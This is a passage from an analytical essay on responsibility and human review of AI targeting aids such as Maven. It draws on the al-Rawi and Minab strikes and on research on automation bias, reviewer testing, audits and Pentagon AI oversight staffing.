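One reply to both worries is to hold someone higher in the chain of command responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine normally requires a crime by a subordinate. A machine doesn't count as a subordinate, and an officer who honestly believed a false record may not have committed a crime. If the officer committed no crime, the superior isn't liable under this doctrine.

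Commanders can also be responsible for their own decisions. A commander who lets staff act on a list that she knows is wrong one time in ten has made a choice about precautions, and Article 57 applies to her because she helped plan the attacks. Holding her directly responsible is a more promising approach for decision support, because it doesn't require treating the software as a soldier. It also fits the tracing condition, since she understood the risk and can answer for it.

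Prosecutors of war crimes usually have to prove that the accused acted with intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness. Careless planning may not meet any of these standards, even when it kills many people.

Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whether or not a particular officer is proved guilty. It may have to pay compensation if its forces break the laws of war. A state cannot escape responsibility by showing that its analyst and commander relied on wrong information in its database, because the people and the database were all its own. For a victim's family, state responsibility may be the simplest answer to the responsibility gap.

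In practice, families may have no court that will hear their claim, because states are generally immune from being sued in other countries and often restrict combat-related claims in their own courts. The state that carried out the strike also holds the evidence. Compensation may do little to discourage the officials who set the schedule, because they do not pay it themselves.

A third reply is that many people can share the blame. As with Frankfurt's two light switches, blaming an engineer need not reduce the commander's share. After a wrong strike, an inquiry could blame an analyst for failing to pass on a warning, a general for skipping a check, a company for exaggerating what its product could do, and the person who approved the strike for ignoring the video.

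If an organisation waits until after a strike to divide responsibility among forty people, there is a real danger that none of them will feel responsible. This is the usual objection to shared responsibility. The danger is smaller if one person has agreed beforehand to answer for the threshold and another for the age of the records. Blame must also follow what each person did. A programmer who wrote the map's zoom function is not partly to blame for a death just because the target appeared on the map.

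These replies probably close most of the responsibility gap for decision support. They show that somebody, even if not the approver, usually made a choice for which they can fairly be held to account. Identifying that person requires a record of the choice.

### The killing of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official said at the time that the US had used AI to find targets for the wave of strikes. Two years later, when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a military spokesperson replied that the US had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes.

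Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of CENTCOM, said in an interview published by BNN Bloomberg (2024) that Maven helped to find possible targets but did not verify them or fire weapons. "Every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end," she said. She added that when something was wrong, it was usually "pretty obvious".

The US was slow to admit the death. According to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav, the military accepted in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In July 2025 a Department of Defense report confirmed the death of one adult man. A US Air Force general signed a letter of condolence to al-Rawi's family.

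Airwars describes this as apparently the first time the US military has officially acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. Moore's remarks were about the strikes in general, so it is unclear whether Maven found the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi or staff chose it without AI.

Moore may have been right that people checked every step, but if the military can't tell which strikes involved AI, it can't count how often those people missed the software's mistakes. It also can't show that the software wasn't at fault in this case, even if that's true.

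The US could accept that its forces had killed al-Rawi without knowing what Maven had done, because the aircraft and the bomb were American either way. The missing records matter more for deciding whether the strike broke the law. A civilian's death does not by itself prove a violation, so an investigator would have to know what information the planners had and what else they could feasibly have checked.

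Blaming the right individual takes more still, because it depends on how the target was chosen. Suppose Maven had put a box around the wrong building and an analyst had accepted it in a few seconds. The fault might lie mostly with whoever had approved the software for that kind of terrain, or with whoever had given the analyst so little time. If an officer had instead picked the building himself from a street map, the letter of condolence would be the same, but neither of those people would have had any part in the mistake.

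## Measures meant to make human review effective

Requiring a human reviewer doesn't make the reviewer good at catching a machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers catch more of them, mostly in laboratories and hospitals, and airport security has used one of these methods for many years. There are no public results from testing any of them in military targeting.

### How well people and AI do together

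Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). The experiments compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together did better than people alone, by 0.64 of a standard deviation, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 of a standard deviation.

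How well people and AI did together depended on which was better to begin with. In one bird-identification task, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. A person who is good at a task can probably tell when the machine has got it wrong. Someone barely better than chance has little basis for overruling it, and is likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one when she does.

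The type of task also mattered. Human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when they had to choose among options, as an approver does, and slightly better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

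Comparing a human-software team with whichever of the two does better alone sets a demanding standard. An army often doesn't know in advance whether its officers or its software would do better, and it may have good moral or legal reasons not to let the software act alone. The average also counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who made several harmless mistakes but stopped one strike on a school would appear to make results worse.

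Later studies have had mixed results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening in more than 100,000 women had much more encouraging results. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers than the control group, with 44 per cent less reading and hardly any more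 false alarms. The hospitals had decided beforehand which cases deserved most human attention, instead of leaving each doctor to judge when to trust the software.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. The policies also make it easier to adopt a poor system, because an agency can answer complaints about errors by pointing to the human reviewer, then blame the reviewer for missed errors and keep the system. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

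Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it uses one. The public or its representatives would then review both. For the commander's software, the army would have to test officers like her on trucks whose contents it knew, and publish, or at least disclose to legislators, how many bakery trucks they had approved.

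This is a good objection to a rule that requires only a signature, but it is less persuasive against human review in general. An imperfect reviewer can still prevent some harm, and a committee can approve systems as uncritically as an officer can approve targets. But Green's demand for evidence seems right, and an organisation can apply it to each of the remedies below.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

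Asking people for their own answer first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting what the screen shows. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people choosing a lower-carbohydrate substitute for an ingredient in a meal. One design asked people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ones that simply displayed the suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed some of it.

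People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that chose its software by user ratings would probably reject them. The designs also gave the most help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it less.

Professionals respond similarly, but with a drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's findings. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing them agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them less open to good advice as well as bad. It did not slow them down, which weakens the usual objection that this step takes too much time.

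Under this measure, the commander would watch the drone video without a label and write down what she thought the truck was. The cadets at West Point answered first and did comparatively well, though their training and task may explain that. But the commander would still know that the truck was on her screen because somebody had nominated it. To hide that, her unit would have to mix in videos of trucks that nobody had nominated, which would give her more to watch.

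### Evidence against the target

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that telling people to be fair and unbiased reduced their bias much less than asking them whether they would have judged the same evidence differently if it had supported the other side. Software can prompt a similar exercise by listing the points against its recommendation.

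Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI*. Their system gave people evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. People made more accurate decisions than with an ordinary recommendation and relied less on the AI, although they also rejected it slightly more often when it was right.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case where contrary evidence might have helped. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire. His men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed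 the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

All his reports supported the same conclusion, so software that merely summarised them would have made him more certain. It could have helped only by adding information the reports lacked, such as the positions of the other platoons. War on the Rocks proposes a more ambitious form, in which a second AI would act as a "red team" and continuously challenge each target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. But a language model can write a plausible objection to almost anything, and if every target came with three objections, officers would soon learn to skip them. A red team is more likely to be useful if it has its own sources and raises objections only when it finds a problem.

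### Planting errors to see who catches them

Airport X-ray screeners look for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert and measure their performance, software sometimes adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag. After the screener marks the bag or lets it pass, the machine reveals that the weapon was added and records the result. This technique, called threat image projection, gives the airport a set of cases with known answers, which a targeting cell rarely has.

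It may also make the screeners better, because people overlook things they rarely find. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), reports that volunteers looking for tools among other objects missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. People checking software that rarely makes mistakes face much the same problem.

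A screener's high score on planted images doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works. She might recognise the style of the planted pictures, or a colleague might fail to search a bag she has flagged. Sending a person through with a fake bomb tests the screening and the search together. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screening in 67 of 70 tests.

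An army could similarly plant a target nomination for a truck it knew belonged to a bakery. To keep anyone from striking the truck, the planted file would need a block that no approval could remove. Alternatively, the army could run the tests only in exercises, though officers might try harder there than usual. It would also need many planted files to estimate an officer's detection rate precisely. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74 to 85 per cent, but reviewing 200 planted files takes time she could have spent on real ones.

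### Confidence figures and explanations

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that 90 per cent of the nominations marked "90 per cent" are correct. Calibration alone is not much help to a reviewer. If 950 of 1,000 nominations are right, a system that marks every one "95 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help the reviewer identify the 50 that are wrong.

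Suppose a system gives 100 of 1,000 files a confidence score of 60 per cent and the other 900 a score of 99 per cent, and that its judgement is wrong on 40 of the first group and about ten of the second. These scores are well calibrated, and a reviewer can find four-fifths of the errors by studying a tenth of the files. She would still probably miss a school that the database listed as a naval facility, because the system's confidence is based on the data it has.

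Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust how much they trusted an AI but did not by themselves improve the joint decisions. To improve those decisions, people also need to know something the machine does not. For example, a commander can use a low score only if she has a video, an analyst or a map to consult.

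Explanations of an AI's recommendations have a mixed record. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people had to find the way out of a maze. When the maze was hard, a highlighted route let them check the AI's answer much faster than they could solve the maze themselves, and they followed fewer wrong answers.

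An explanation therefore seems to help when it makes the software's conclusion easy to check. "Vehicle behaviour consistent with rocket transport" gives the commander nothing to check. A link to the four seconds of video in which the software labelled an object a launcher tube lets her see that the object is a rolled-up awning.

### Training, a second reviewer and a limit on the pace

The commander's instructors showed her only exercises in which the software was right. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested the opposite approach by letting some trainees experience failures of an automated aid. Those trainees then checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training people about automation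 bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but did not reduce how often they missed what the machine failed to flag.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an assessment of each scan that supposedly came from an AI. When the assessment was right, the least and most experienced radiologists both assessed about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced assessed 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

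Adding a second reviewer may help less than people expect. In Skitka and colleagues' simulated flights, two-person crews watching the same automation were as likely as individuals to follow its wrong advice and to miss problems it had not reported. A second reviewer is more likely to help if she uses different sources and gives her verdict before seeing the first reviewer's or the software's. That roughly doubles the labour, unless the organisation sends her only the doubtful or most dangerous cases, much as the Swedish hospitals did.

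Medicine also limits the pace of some human reviews. American laboratory rules allow a technician to examine by eye no more than 100 slides of cervical cells a day, over at least eight hours, which leaves almost five minutes for each. The laboratory must also have someone re-examine at least a tenth of the cases the technician called negative, so it looks for missed cancers as well as false alarms. A similar rule for targeting would cap approvals per hour and require a colleague to recheck a sample.

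A cap on how many files an officer may review in a given period gives her time to check each one, but it doesn't ensure that she uses it. She could approve a file in ten seconds and then wait for the next. The cap also forces the army to find more reviewers or accept fewer strikes. That may be its main benefit, because the people who set the pace of strikes would have to allow for the time that checking takes.

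### What an organisation has to record

These measures are of little use if nobody knows whether they work. To find out whether its approvers decide anything, an organisation should keep at least the following records.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each case and which evidence the approver opened | Whether she could have read the file, and whether doubtful cases get more of her time | A file can stay open while she does something else |
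| The approver's answer before and after seeing the recommendation | How often the software changes her mind, and in which direction | The first answer means little if she already knows what the software thinks |
| Override rate (the share of recommendations she rejects) | A sudden change after a software update or on a busy shift | It doesn't show whether the rejected recommendations were wrong |
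| Approval rates for right and wrong nominations | Whether her review separates the two | Someone has to establish the truth independently, for refusals too |
| Software version, ranking and warnings on the screen | What an investigator needs to reconstruct the decision | It does not show what she noticed |

The override rate is the easiest of these measures to count, but also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. Suppose two units each review 1,000 nominations and reject 20. In the first unit, the software made 20 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, it made 200 and the reviewers caught 20, so they approved 180 wrong targets. Both units have an override rate of 2 per cent. A high rate doesn't prove that review works either, and if a commander demanded one, officers would soon reject targets just to meet it.

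An audit can tell the units apart. Suppose an officer approves 1,900 nominations and refuses 100. Auditors check a random 190 of her approvals and all of her refusals. They find nine wrong targets among the approvals, which implies about 90 among all 1,900, and 60 among the refusals. She therefore approved about 60 per cent of the wrong nominations and 98 per cent of the right ones. If the auditors had checked only her approvals, they would have known that about 5 per cent were wrong but not whether she had improved on the software. The auditors also need evidence from outside the targeting database, or they will repeat its mistakes.

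### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

After the strike on the school in Minab, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the software now flags inconsistent intelligence and helps analysts work out whether a building is used for civilian or military purposes. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing civilian protection as a focus of the company's sales message.

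The changes address a weakness in the military's AI. Albergotti reported in March that it was mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed sites already on a list.

A check of this kind is safer than a recommendation to strike, because a mistaken flag only delays a strike, while a mistaken recommendation can lead to a death. But the check will miss some errors, and reviewers may miss them too if they rely on it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and a reviewer working alone catches 40. Her unit then installs a check that flags 40 of the wrong nominations and 95 of the right ones. If she catches 36 of the 40 flagged errors and reviews the unflagged files as carefully as before, she will also catch eight of the other ten errors, and only six will get through. If she reads only the flagged files, 14 will get through, four more than when she worked alone.

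Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that when an early computer program for detecting breast cancer failed to mark a cancer, mammogram readers who used it were more likely to miss the cancer than readers without it. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that American clinics that adopted such programs recalled more healthy women and performed about a fifth more biopsies, but did not clearly find more cancers.

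A target flagged by Maven's new checks stays on the list unless a person acts. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven does not remove targets by itself and cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. Before Minab, commanders had approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence was old. The checks would protect people better if a flag blocked the strike until a named officer had resolved it and recorded how.

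### Who would run the checks

These measures need staff to write the procedures, plant the test cases and read the logs. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office responsible for this kind of work. The office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026).

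The GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, too few to represent them all. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. If nobody monitors a system, there will be no records for judging the people who approve its outputs.

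A council meant to help the department's components apply the principles stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that during the gap, four components ran into problems that joint work could have eased. The GAO recommended more staff and a charter with fixed duties and a meeting schedule, and the Pentagon agreed to both. One of the GAO's arguments was that these shortfalls could slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI.

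In 2025 the department had also moved its main AI office lower in the hierarchy, from reporting directly to the deputy secretary to sitting under the research and engineering chief. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the office, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it could now work much more quickly. Both may be right, since an office can deliver its own software faster while losing the authority to delay software built by others.

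The civilian-harm specialists whom the defence secretary cut before the Iran war did a related job. New software can do some of their searching, but it cannot replace them in warning a general that the schedule leaves no time to read the results.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes that grave harm to civilians should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. If one strike exposes a fault in a shared database, every later strike that relies on that database carries the same risk until someone finds the cause. A pause in the middle of a war would hinder the war effort, so whoever writes the rule would have to specify how much of the campaign to stop. After Minab, for example, a narrow pause could have covered only strikes on fixed sites with old records.

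### When waiting costs lives

Officers make the serious objection that the truck may fire its rockets at a town while the commander is watching a video, answering a questionnaire and waiting for a colleague. War on the Rocks acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and that an army acting more slowly than its enemy may lose.

The harm done by a delay depends on the target. Suppose that 5 per cent of the vehicles nominated as rocket launchers are something else, that a ten-minute check would reveal four-fifths of these mistakes and that each mistaken strike would kill four civilians. Checking then saves an average of 0.16 lives per nomination (0.05 × 0.8 × 4). If a real launcher has a 2 per cent chance of firing in those ten minutes and would kill five people, waiting loses an average of about 0.095 lives (0.95 × 0.02 × 5), so the check is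 worth making. If the chance of firing is 10 per cent, waiting loses about 0.475 lives and the commander should probably not wait. In practice she would be guessing at most of these numbers, and fear of the rockets would tend to push her guesses towards striking without the check.

An army usually loses almost nothing by spending ten more minutes on a building that has stood in the same place for ten years, and staff can check it weeks before a war. A single time limit for every target would therefore be a mistake. An army could allow quick approval for a launcher that is about to fire, but require a fresh image, a search of public sources and an independent reviewer for a fixed site such as the school in Minab, which nobody would have had to check under fire.
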